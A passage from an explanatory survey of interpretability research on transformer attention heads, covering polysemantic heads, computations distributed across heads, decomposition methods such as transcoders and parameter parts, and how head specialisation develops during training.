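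A list can also look mixed because the SAE is imperfect. Two raters found a clear explanation for only about 80% of a random sample of features from all layers. If the annotator counted unexplained features as unrelated, and each of the ten features had an independent 80% chance of being clear, a head with a single job would pass the test only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the figure of 14 could be a serious undercount. However, such a head would have at most two exceptions 68% of the time, and only 22 of the 144 heads had so few, so imperfect features alone probably cannot explain why so few heads look monosemantic.

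The lists also showed roughly how heads differ with depth. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly wrote features for single tokens, pairs of tokens and other surface patterns. Features became more abstract in the middle layers, where some heads, for example, wrote features for phrases about reasoning and justification. In the last layer, most features were about grammar again.

### Checking the lists without an SAE

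The top features of head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10) suggested that it does two unrelated jobs. One is copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". The other is completing web addresses, such as the string of characters after "pic.twitter.com/". Kissane and colleagues wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the 12 heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks, so the model relies on it for both. Testing only one task would have made the head look specialised.

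The lists also helped explain why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Many of the top features of 5.1 fired only when a repeated prefix was at least two tokens long, as in "A B C … A B", where the prefix is "A B" and the next token should be C. On random tokens with a one-token prefix, 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3, while 5.5 scored about 0.7. With longer prefixes, the score of 5.1 rose above 0.7.

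An intervention on ordinary text gave the same result. The researchers took passages with a matching prefix of at least two tokens and replaced the prefix's second-to-last token with a random one, so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. So head 5.1, unlike 5.5, needs a long match. The usual induction test would not show this difference, because it repeats a long random sequence, and nearly every token in the second copy has a long matching prefix.

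If their job is described only as "induction", the two heads do the same thing and one looks redundant, but they differ if the description includes the length of the prefix.

### A head with three separate behaviours

A second approach is to look at where a head attends across a wide range of text. This is the main purpose of HeadVis, the Anthropic tool that Luger and colleagues used to study the rhyme and same-set heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. They also examined two heads whose roles were already known from narrower studies.

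*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a language model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to work out how wide the earlier lines were, and some early heads help by attending from each newline to the previous one.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a wider sample of text changed the description of heads that attend from a newline to the previous newline. In records of code changes, some of them attended to the marker "@@" instead, which is a sensible place to start counting characters in that format. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The heads still seem to do one job, but "find where the count starts" describes it better than "find the previous newline".

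Luger and colleagues found that one line-width head also does two things unrelated to line width. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also often attends from one part of a long word to another, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The three behaviours could be one, because tokens that look different to a person might produce similar vectors inside the head. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest. For each pair, they took the query vector at the attending token, the key vector at the attended token, and the output vector that the head moved between them. They then ran principal component analysis separately on the queries, keys and outputs to find the directions along which each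 set varied most.

In all three analyses, the years, words and newlines formed distinct clusters in the first few components. The query and key clusters suggest that the head matches each kind of pair differently, and the output clusters suggest that it also writes something different in each case. These clusters and the attention patterns made Luger and colleagues fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. The three behaviours covered most of the examples they examined.

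Separate clusters do not prove that a head does separate jobs, though. A head that only copied the previous token might have one cluster of outputs for digits and another for words. The directions with the most variation may also have little effect on the attention scores. Luger and colleagues treat the method as a way to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

Even when a behaviour is clearly real, examples may not reveal its limits. When Luger and colleagues broke down the head's attention scores for individual years, the main contribution came from a feature for the token "1" paired with a feature for the three digits after it. This suggested that the head would join every year from 1000 to 1999. When they changed only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly from 1000 to 1986, but not for later years. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had suggested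 a cut-off. Strong examples are poorly suited to finding one because they include only cases in which the head did attend. Testing every input is practical when there are only a thousand years to try, but not for most features of language.

### A narrow role that may be part of a broad one

The other head at first seemed to specialise in multiple-choice questions. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the same model what year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). A small group of heads connected option B to the answer. Their attention scores depended on "correct answer" features at the tokens of the right option. When the researchers suppressed these features at option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

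Kamath and colleagues named each head after its role on the prompt being studied and generally did not expect that role to be its only one. Correct answer features may not account for all multiple-choice answers. If the options come before the question, the vectors at the options cannot contain information about which one is correct, because attention runs only backwards. The essay *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models and rejects these features as an explanation, although its author accepts that the analysis could miss a mechanism that acts indirectly or shares heads with another mechanism.

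Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads, which they call the answer-selection head, on general text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was active in other contexts, including dialogues between two speakers and a sentiment classification task. In the cases they analysed, its OV circuit did the same thing, copying content from the attended token. When the model was about to mention something, the head's QK circuit matched that position with an earlier token that the model had marked as the relevant one. Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question would be one instance of this broader job.

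Clustering did not show whether the head does one job or several, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. The features gave mixed evidence, since the cases had a similar structure but involved entirely different features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

Luger and colleagues multiplied these features by the head's key weights to find out whether the head treats them alike. Two features can be at right angles in the residual stream and still produce the same key. If W_K is the single row (1, 1), for example, it turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into 1, so any query gives them the same score. After the multiplication, the features closest to "correct answer" were also about relevant content, even though they had been nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. They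 covered broader contexts than multiple-choice questions. When the researchers did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

Closeness alone is weak evidence, because the researchers searched a dictionary of 10 million features and a head's key vectors have few entries. If key vectors had 128 entries, the closest of 10 million random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of nearly 0.5 with a given feature. The common theme among the closest features is stronger evidence.

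Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they are not fully convinced. They analysed only a handful of examples and do not have a description of the head precise enough to check the whole dataset for exceptions.

Such checks are becoming possible for many more heads. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public interpretability website.

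### How many jobs is it?

The number of jobs a head does depends partly on how broadly researchers describe them. All ten top features of head 5.10 in GPT-2 small respond to the topic or context of a text and promote words that fit it. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that one could equally call it a monosemantic "context" head. Reclassifying heads like this one would lower the 90% figure even though the evidence would be the same, so the figure is a lower bound only for a given standard of what counts as related.

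*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a similar problem with heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Second" after "First". One such head also promoted acronyms, copied earlier tokens, and promoted items greater than an earlier one. The last behaviour overlaps with succession, since a number's successor is always greater than the number. Succession and acronym prediction can also occur in the same context. After "the First Limited Corporation", the head could reasonably promote either "Second" or "FLC", so sorting examples by context would not separate these two behaviours.

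*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* found what it calls "general-purpose" heads, which attend to the relevant words for more than one phenomenon or improve the translation of several when researchers increase the heads' attention. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly in tests of both formality and inflection. The study suggests that such heads write some information that is useful for several tasks, which would mean that each head may do only one job.

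A broad description of a head is better than a list of narrow ones only if it predicts the head's behaviour on new text at least as well. A broad enough description can cover any set of behaviours. For example, "connects a token to an earlier related token" covers the line-width head's behaviour on newlines, years and words, but it wrongly predicts strong attention within 1990 and does not predict which of the many other related tokens the head ignores.

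The choice of text also affects how many jobs a researcher finds for a head. On multiple-choice questions alone, the answer-selection head appears to have one narrow job. General text reveals its other uses but contains few multiple-choice questions, so a researcher who started there could easily have missed its role in selecting answers. A list based on an SAE's weights only partly avoids this problem, because the SAE learned its features from a particular collection of text.

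### Polysemanticity without superposition

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. If it fires on both plural nouns and brackets, later layers need other information to distinguish the two. A head can avoid this ambiguity because what it writes depends on the token it attends to. The product W_O W_V can map different features of that token to different directions. In GPT-2 small, each head can write to as many as 64 independent directions.

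Suppose a head writes (1, 0) when it moves information about a plural noun and (0, 1) when it moves information about a year. A later component that reads only the first number gets 1 for the noun and 0 for the year, so it can use the output of one job and ignore the other. If a neuron wrote (1, 0) in both cases, the component would get 1 both times and could not tell them apart. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, meaning that it can do unrelated jobs and keep their outputs separate without help from other heads.

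They say that a neuron cannot do this, and that a polysemantic neuron involves superposition by definition. This is too strong under the definition in the first section, where the two-neuron layer had polysemantic neurons but no superposition. A weaker contrast between neurons and heads still holds, because later layers had to combine both neurons to recover either feature, whereas they can separate a head's jobs from its output alone.

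A head with several jobs has only one set of attention weights at each position, so two jobs that apply at the same token compete for attention. The line-width head mostly avoids this because its three behaviours start from different tokens: a newline, the last three digits of a year, and the end of a word. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head involves superposition. It could keep its jobs in separate directions and still share some of them with other heads.

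### Splitting a head into parts

Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test of polysemanticity. For the line-width head, a researcher would look for the weights of three new heads, one each for years, words and newlines, and check that their outputs add up to the output of the original:

output_i ≈ output_i(years) + output_i(words) + output_i(newlines)

They present splitting a head into several heads that each handle one behaviour as a goal for future research, and have not yet done it. The new heads must do more than add up to the original, because any head can be split trivially. If three matrices sum to W_O W_V, three heads that use these matrices and keep the original attention pattern will reproduce the head's output exactly, even if all three take part in every behaviour. Each new head must also contribute almost nothing to the behaviours it does not handle, which is harder to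 achieve. Softmax adds to the difficulty, because each new head still has to attend to something when its behaviour does not apply.

A successful split would still leave the question of how broadly to define a job. The answer-selection head could perhaps be divided into one part for multiple-choice questions and another for dialogue, even if a single rule explains both. Avoiding needless splits requires some measure of simplicity. Jermyn and colleagues suggest one from an earlier attempt to replace a whole attention layer with many simpler heads. They give each new head a cost of

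cost = (‖QK‖ × ‖OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

QK and OV stand for the matrices of the two circuits. The norm is the nuclear norm, which equals K for a matrix that acts on K independent directions with strength 1.

Suppose a head follows three unrelated rules, each with its own cue and its own output. Both norms are 3, so with β = 0.75 the penalty is 9^0.75, or 5.2. Three separate heads would have a penalty of 1 each, for a total of 3, so splitting the head gives the lower penalty. Suppose instead that the head responds to any of three cues and can copy any of three kinds of content, in every combination. The penalty is again 5.2, but a separate head for each cue would still have to copy all three kinds of content. Each would have a penalty of 3^0.75, or 2.3, for a total of 6.8, so keeping the head whole gives the lower penalty.

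By this standard, the line-width head should probably be split if its behaviours are as independent as they look. The answer-selection head should probably stay whole, because it copies in the same way after every kind of match. Jermyn and colleagues' replacement layer learned some heads for single rules and others that seemed to do induction, but the results were messy. They suspect the training procedure caused this and think the approach could work.

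Other methods are easier to train but do not show how many jobs a head does. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a layer's heads with many more small ones, only a few of which are active on each token. Each small head writes along a single direction, as each feature of an attention SAE does. Luger and colleagues point out that such methods break a broad job like copying into many pieces, as happened with the induction head and its hundreds of features. Splitting one head at a time also assumes that each job belongs to a single head, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the functional parts of attention layers usually span several heads.

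## Jobs spread over several heads

Dividing a head into one part per job only helps if a single head does each job. Backup heads show that several heads can do similar work. Heads that produce a feature together are harder to detect when none of them seems to produce it alone.

### Two noisy heads and one clean feature

Suppose two heads write along the same direction at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". Let f be +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, and let n be an unrelated quantity that varies from sentence to sentence. The first head writes f + n and the second writes f − n.

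| Subject | n | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 12 | 13 | −11 | 2 |
| Plural | −5 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Singular | 12 | 11 | −13 | −2 |
| Singular | −5 | −6 | 4 | −2 |

Later layers read only the sum of the two heads' outputs, 2f, which gives the subject's number without error. If the noise n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, a linear probe on either head alone has an accuracy of at most Φ(2/20), or 54%. The feature accounts for about 1% of the variance in each head's output, and each head's strongest examples would be sentences with an extreme n. But mean ablation of either head would leave the other's noise uncancelled and make the choice of verb almost random. Each head would then look essential for grammatical number, although neither one's output shows it clearly.

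Training may spread a job over several heads when one head cannot do it alone. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. Each state tends to emit its own token, and at every step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the current state from earlier tokens.

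If x is 1/2, the process changes state at every step. Without any evidence, the probability that it is now in state A is 1/3. That probability is 0 if the process was in A one step ago, 1/2 if it was there two steps ago, and 1/4 if it was there three steps ago. The same evidence therefore alternately lowers and raises the probability with each further step back. In general, the influence of a token n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, which here gives −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on.

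Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce these alternating signs. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a model with one head performed worse and represented the hidden state incompletely. With two heads, the OV circuits wrote in opposite directions, and the patterns acted as the positive and negative parts of one signal:

A⁽¹⁾(n) ‖v⁽¹⁾‖ − A⁽²⁾(n) ‖v⁽²⁾‖ ∝ (1 − 3x)ⁿ

Here A(n) is a head's attention to the token n steps back, and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector the head writes from that token. One head covers the even distances and the other covers the odd ones. These heads are easier to interpret than the noisy pair above because each has a regular pattern, but the rule can't be inferred from either pattern alone.

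### Independent computations in shared heads

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model that tracks several unrelated processes gives each its own head. Several independent hidden processes each emit a sub-token, and the model receives only a single token that encodes the combination. Before training, the subspaces for the different processes overlap substantially. After training, each process has its own subspace of about two dimensions, at right angles to the others. This separation is already visible in the token embeddings, before any attention head has acted.

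Heads need not follow the same division. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) examined transformers trained on data of this kind, where the correct update for each process is known from theory. Some heads specialised in one process, some worked together on one process, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the statistics of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. Individual heads could look uninterpretable even when the group carried out exactly the predicted computation.

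The study's measure for recovering that computation is effective subspace attention, which it defines as a scalar that combines attention patterns with OV routing to give the heads' joint contribution to a subspace. In the simplest case, each head only scales a process's information as it writes it into that process's subspace F. A quantity that fits the definition is then

effective attention_ij(F) = Σ_h A⁽ʰ⁾_ij s_h(F)

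where s_h(F) is the scaling factor, which can be negative. The two-head formula of Piotrowski and colleagues has the same form, with one positive and one negative factor. The following numbers are invented to show how it works for two processes, F and G.

| | Attention one token back | Attention two tokens back | Scaling for F | Scaling for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
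| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Both heads attend to both tokens and write into both subspaces. For F, the effective attention one token back is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and two tokens back it is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. For G, these values are 0 and 0.6. Each process therefore uses exactly one token, although neither attention pattern shows this. Two specialised heads, each attending to one token and scaling it by 0.6, would give the same result. Training on the task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, so such different arrangements can all be correct.

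### Distribution and superposition

A computation is distributed if several heads carry it out together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the company Goodfire, reserves the term "superposition" for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads those computations are spread across. In the example above, two computations share two heads, so they are distributed but not in superposition.

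A third process that needs equal amounts of information from both tokens would change that. If both heads scale its information by 0.3, its effective attention is 0.3 on each token, and two heads perform three computations without error. This works because there are only two tokens. If each of the three processes needed a different token out of three, no scaling of two fixed attention patterns could serve all of them exactly, and some would receive interference from the wrong tokens.

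Other researchers use a looser test. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* uses "attention superposition" to mean that one unit of computation is spread across several heads and that one head contains several units. The two-process example would pass this test even though it has no more computations than heads. More evidence bears on the looser test, because most findings in language models concern how computations are spread across heads.

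Toy models show that the stricter kind is possible. Anthropic researchers constructed a case in 2024 in which two heads held five known computations. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a one-layer model with two heads learned to solve its task perfectly, even though what it had to copy from one token depended on other tokens that the copying head did not attend to. The task pushed the heads to form interference patterns between their outputs.

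### Splitting the weights into removable parts

Finding distributed computations in a language model requires units that can cross the boundaries between heads. The Goodfire researchers look for them in the weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. Given an input h, it outputs u_c multiplied by v_c · h. The method can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent computations in superposition.

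A second network, trained alongside the parts, predicts how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. If a part's importance is 0, removing some or all of it must not change the model's output much, while a part with an importance of 1 must stay. Training also penalises rating parts as important too often, so each token has to be explained with few of them.

Unneeded parts must be removable in any combination. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that only removed them together. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter rule. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers test random ones and ones that an adversarial search selects to do as much damage as possible.

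They applied the method to a 67-million-parameter language model with four layers of six heads. They allotted 38,912 parts across its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. Processing a token required 205 of these parts on average.

The parts meet the removal requirement only approximately. Randomly scaling down unneeded parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training compute. With adversarial searches, the divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some supposedly unneeded parts still matter in the worst combinations. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

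The query matrices of a layer's six heads form one large matrix, so the writing direction u_c of a query part has one slice per head. The slice lengths indicate which heads the part is in, much like the head shares of features in an attention-layer SAE. In layer 1 (counting from zero), no query or key part was confined to a single head. Goodfire's researchers consider this only weak evidence of distributed computation, because a slice can have nonzero length without doing anything useful.

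### Attention to recent tokens

Attention to the previous token, which the researchers traced in detail, provides better evidence. Head 1 in layer 1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend there substantially. The layer's largest query part, number 316, is important on 96.7% of tokens, and its largest key part, number 329, on 99.8%.

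A head's attention score is a sum over all pairs of query and key parts. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the pair formed by query part q and key part k contributes

(v_q · h_i) × (u_qᵀ R u_k) × (v_k · h_j)

The first factor measures how strongly the attending position activates the query part, and the last measures how strongly the attended position activates the key part. The model represents word order with R, a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The middle factor uses only one head's slices, so each head has its own value for it.

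Parts 316 and 329 are almost always active, so their contribution depends mainly on the middle factor. In head 1 and other heads of the layer, this factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. This would make all these heads favour recent tokens regardless of the text's content.

The researchers tested this by removing query parts from the weights one at a time. Removing part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect on this attention. In a second test, they left the weights unchanged and subtracted only the contribution of the 316–329 pair from the attention scores. This destroyed attention to recent tokens in all heads where it had been moderate or strong.

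The heads share a rule for where to attend but seem to move different information. Five of the six heads appear to take part. The subspaces these heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and those they wrote to overlapped only a little more. One possible benefit is that several heads can carry more information from the previous token than one head's 128 dimensions allow.

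These results could come from one previous-token computation that spans five heads, or from five heads that each have a separate previous-token rule. The method would tend to merge five separate rules. If their query weights all read the same nearly constant direction, the rules add up to a single rank-one part, and the training penalties favour using one part over five. Removing part 316 would then disable all five rules. The heads overlap little in what they read, which makes separate rules plausible.

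The spread also varies between behaviours. Query part 316 also pairs with a key part for punctuation, newlines and similar tokens. This pair affects nearly every head, but at different ranges. Head 4 can attend to these tokens from many positions away, while heads 0 and 5 attend to them from only a few. By contrast, a query part for verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with key parts for "it" and "there", as in "it is" or "there seems". This query part is mostly in head 3, with a smaller share in head 5 and almost nothing elsewhere.

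### Is there a confirmed case in a real model?

In May 2026, the month after Goodfire's paper, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they suspected some units of attention were spread across heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are examined together. The heads that track line width in Claude Haiku 3.5 do not qualify, because each makes sense alone even though they implement something complex together.

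By this standard, Goodfire's previous-token case does not qualify either. Head 1 is recognisable on its own as a previous-token head, and the others show the same pattern more weakly. The ICML study does have heads that are uninterpretable individually but precise as a group, but its transformers were trained on artificial processes. Neither result contradicts Anthropic's statement, and there is still no confirmed example.

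Anthropic's own earlier evidence was indirect. Jermyn and colleagues had reported in 2025 that they were more confident of attention superposition after experiments with multitoken transcoders. An ordinary transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input. A multitoken transcoder also moves information between tokens, using a separate mixture of the model's attention patterns for each learned feature:

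strength_i = Σ_j (Σ_h ℓ_h A⁽ʰ⁾_ij) x_j

Here x_j is the feature's strength at the source token, and the weights ℓ_h, called head loadings, specify how much the feature uses each head. The loadings can be negative, so a feature can subtract one head's pattern from another's.

When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The features also looked worse, and more of them connected seemingly unrelated tokens. They called this a "moderate update" towards superposition. Duplication could explain much of the increase in active features, though. If three heads all move the same feature, a transcoder restricted to single heads may need three copies of it, even if the layer has no more computations than heads. Duplication is a weaker explanation for why more features connected seemingly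 unrelated tokens.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, gives similar evidence, because about 25% of its small replacement heads draw on several original heads. One of them, in Pythia-160M, predicts "you" when the context suggests a repetition, and it comes almost equally from heads 0 and 7 in layer 5. But both are induction heads, so each is again recognisable on its own.

Some computations may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. They chose the two layers with the model's clearest induction heads, so these layers may overlap more than most pairs.

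### What could replace the head as a unit

Multitoken transcoders, low-rank sparse attention and parameter parts can all represent work that crosses heads, but each draws the boundaries in a different place.

| Unit | Where it attends | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Multitoken transcoder feature | A mixture of the original heads' patterns | One direction |
| Lorsa head | A newly learned pattern, shared with a group of other units | One direction |
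| Parameter parts | A sum over pairs of query and key parts | A combination of value and output parts |

Multitoken transcoders and Lorsa split copying into many pieces, as attention-layer SAEs do. Lorsa, for example, has separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian text. In multitoken transcoders, researchers can partly remedy this by grouping induction features with similar head loadings, since many have almost identical ones. Jermyn and colleagues found that the resulting clusters had a smooth range of sizes. Many small clusters and a few large ones would be expected if attention had two natural kinds of job, one narrow and one broad. The clusters therefore do not show where one job ends and another begins.

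Multitoken transcoders also take the model's attention patterns as given. For instance, they can show that a feature moves information from the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but not how the model chose that option.

Lorsa learns its own query and key weights, so researchers can at least investigate why a unit attends where it does. Accuracy dropped when the researchers gave these weights fewer dimensions, so they kept the original number of dimensions and made groups of units share weights. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units per layer share 96 sets of query and key weights. The units in a group sometimes have no clear connection in meaning, which raises doubts about whether researchers can interpret them separately. Most of the units also ended up inactive.

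Some Lorsa units still divide a job in a way that studying whole heads would miss. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

Parameter parts are less prone to needless splitting than transcoder features. When the Goodfire researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 by their count, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features they received. The removal rule probably explains this. If the method split one computation into many narrow copies, random or adversarial masks would leave some unneeded copies switched on, and the output would be wrong.

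The opposite error, merging, does occur, as some parts seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when v_c · h was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. A part can also belong to several behaviours, as query part 316 does, so describing the part alone is not enough to predict what the layer will do. For the punctuation behaviour, the researchers list 17 value parts that tend to be important together with the key part, and understanding what the heads move would require examining all of them.

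Luger and colleagues suspect that no sum of heads with rank-one circuits can approximate every real head well. Jermyn and colleagues ran into this problem earlier, when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single query and key directions. They could not do so accurately with a reasonably small number of pairs, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Luger and colleagues think that most attention units might need only two to six dimensions, and researchers have some experience interpreting units of that size. Others might need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head and would remain hard to interpret even after a perfect decomposition.

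## How specialisation develops with training, data and random seed

Most of the measurements so far describe finished models. Measuring a head throughout training can show when it develops a particular function. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed can show whether a similar head develops that function, or whether any single head does.

### Perturbing one head's weights

The refined local learning coefficient measures how much precision a head's weights need. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their 2024 paper on the differentiation and specialisation of heads. The calculation has three steps:

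1. Measure the trained model's loss ℓ(w*) on a set of texts, where w* stands for its weights.
2. Perturb the weights of one head at random many times, leaving all other weights alone. Favour perturbations that keep the loss low and stay close to w*.
3. Average the loss over the perturbed versions and see how far it has risen.

The estimate is

λ = nβ × (average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*))

where the probability of sampling the weights w is proportional to

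exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

The number nβ sets how strongly the sampling avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it stays near the trained weights.

If moving one weight by a distance v raises the loss by av² and γ is zero, the sampled values of v have a variance of 1/(2nβa). The loss then rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, and the weight contributes ½ to λ, however large a is. A weight that makes no difference to the loss contributes 0, and one that raises the loss by av⁴, which is flatter near zero, contributes ¼. The coefficient therefore roughly counts the directions in which the head's weights have to be right. Halving the tolerated rise in loss shrinks the volume of acceptable weights by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify them.

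This version is "weight-refined" because it perturbs only one component. Researchers can also refine it by data, repeating the procedure with the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

The coefficient depends on the loss, so it is closer to a measure of causal role than of selective response. But it does not measure whether a head performs a single function. A head that follows a simple rule and a head that does almost nothing can both have low values, while a head that has memorised hundreds of unrelated phrases will have a high one.

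### Sixteen heads over 50,000 steps

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. It had about 3 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large text collection drawn from many sources. They first classified the heads by other means, mainly attention patterns and ablation. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads. The other 11 mostly predicted memorised phrases, which the researchers call multigrams.

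The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. When the researchers clustered the curves by shape and size, the clusters matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more phrases ended with higher coefficients. The clustering gives only limited independent support for the head types, because each layer has only eight curves and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye.

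The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly equal coefficients at the end of training, and an induction score would have put them in the same category. On code from GitHub, however, 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient than 1:7, which suggested that 1:6 had become partly specialised for the kinds of repetition found in code. To check, the researchers looked at the predictions that worsened most when they ablated each head. Those for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters.

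Some heads changed function during training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "transactions", but by the end of training it helped to match brackets. The task of predicting "ago" in phrases like "years ago" moved from a head in the first layer to one in the second.

Resample ablation took less computation and gave broadly similar results. Its final ranking of heads was very close to the ranking by the coefficient, although the results differed for some individual heads. Head 1:6, for example, stood out less from the phrase-memorising heads under ablation.

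The theory behind the estimates assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The estimates also depend on the settings. With γ above zero, the weight in the example above contributes nβa/(2nβa + γ) instead of ½. Wang and colleagues used an nβ of 30 and a γ of 200, so a weight with a = 1 would contribute 0.12 and one with a = 100 would contribute 0.48. In practice, the estimate therefore reflects how steeply the loss rises as well as how many directions matter. Nobody knows the true values for a transformer, and the researchers trust the order of the estimates more than the numbers.

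### From one kind of text to single tokens

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, turned the idea into a measure of how a head responds to a small change in the training data. They call it susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on chosen text − overall loss)

The covariance is taken over random perturbations, and its first term counts only changes to the head's own weights. A negative susceptibility means that perturbations of the head that harm the model's predictions overall tend to harm its predictions of the chosen text even more, as expected if the head helps predict that text. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes those predictions worse. The chosen text can be as short as a single token in its context.

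In the same two-layer model, susceptibilities separated the induction heads from those that memorise phrases, but this separation came from a small part of the variation in the data. A single principal component explained 95% of the variance across heads in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it mostly reflected whether the heads as a whole supported or opposed a token. On this measure, the heads respond largely alike, with only minor differences due to specialisation.

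That shared component was even larger early in training. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that it explained 98.8% of the variance over all 16 heads at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. As the component shrank, tokens that induction can predict separated from the rest. Spaces and line breaks also separated, which the researchers had not expected. The overall arrangement was similar in four training runs. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) has since extended the data to 780,000 tokens in context, from 13 parts of the Pile.

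### Grammatical heads need enough data

A model that trains for longer usually also sees more text, so a head that appears late may need more steps or more data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of different sizes. The datasets had between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and they used five random seeds for each size. They evaluated each model at the point in training where it did best on held-out text, using the grammatical-link score, which is the share of words whose grammatical parent receives the most attention.

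The score stayed low on small datasets, rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, then levelled off. Held-out loss also changed abruptly in that range. Results varied most between seeds near this range, as expected if only some runs had crossed a threshold.

Early stopping alone could have produced this result. Models trained on little data soon begin to overfit, so their best checkpoint might come before grammatical heads form. Catteau and colleagues partly addressed this by following models for 15,000 steps. The sudden rise in the score appeared only with large enough datasets, so extra steps did not make up for missing data. But the dataset size needed for the rise depended on the learning rate, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with models trained to convergence.

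The main score also uses the single best head for all links together, so it can show that one head has aligned with grammar, but not that several heads have divided the links between them. When the researchers scored the four most common links separately, using the best head for each, all four scores rose at about the same dataset size. There was therefore no sign that the model learned one kind of link long before another.

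### A model simple enough to solve

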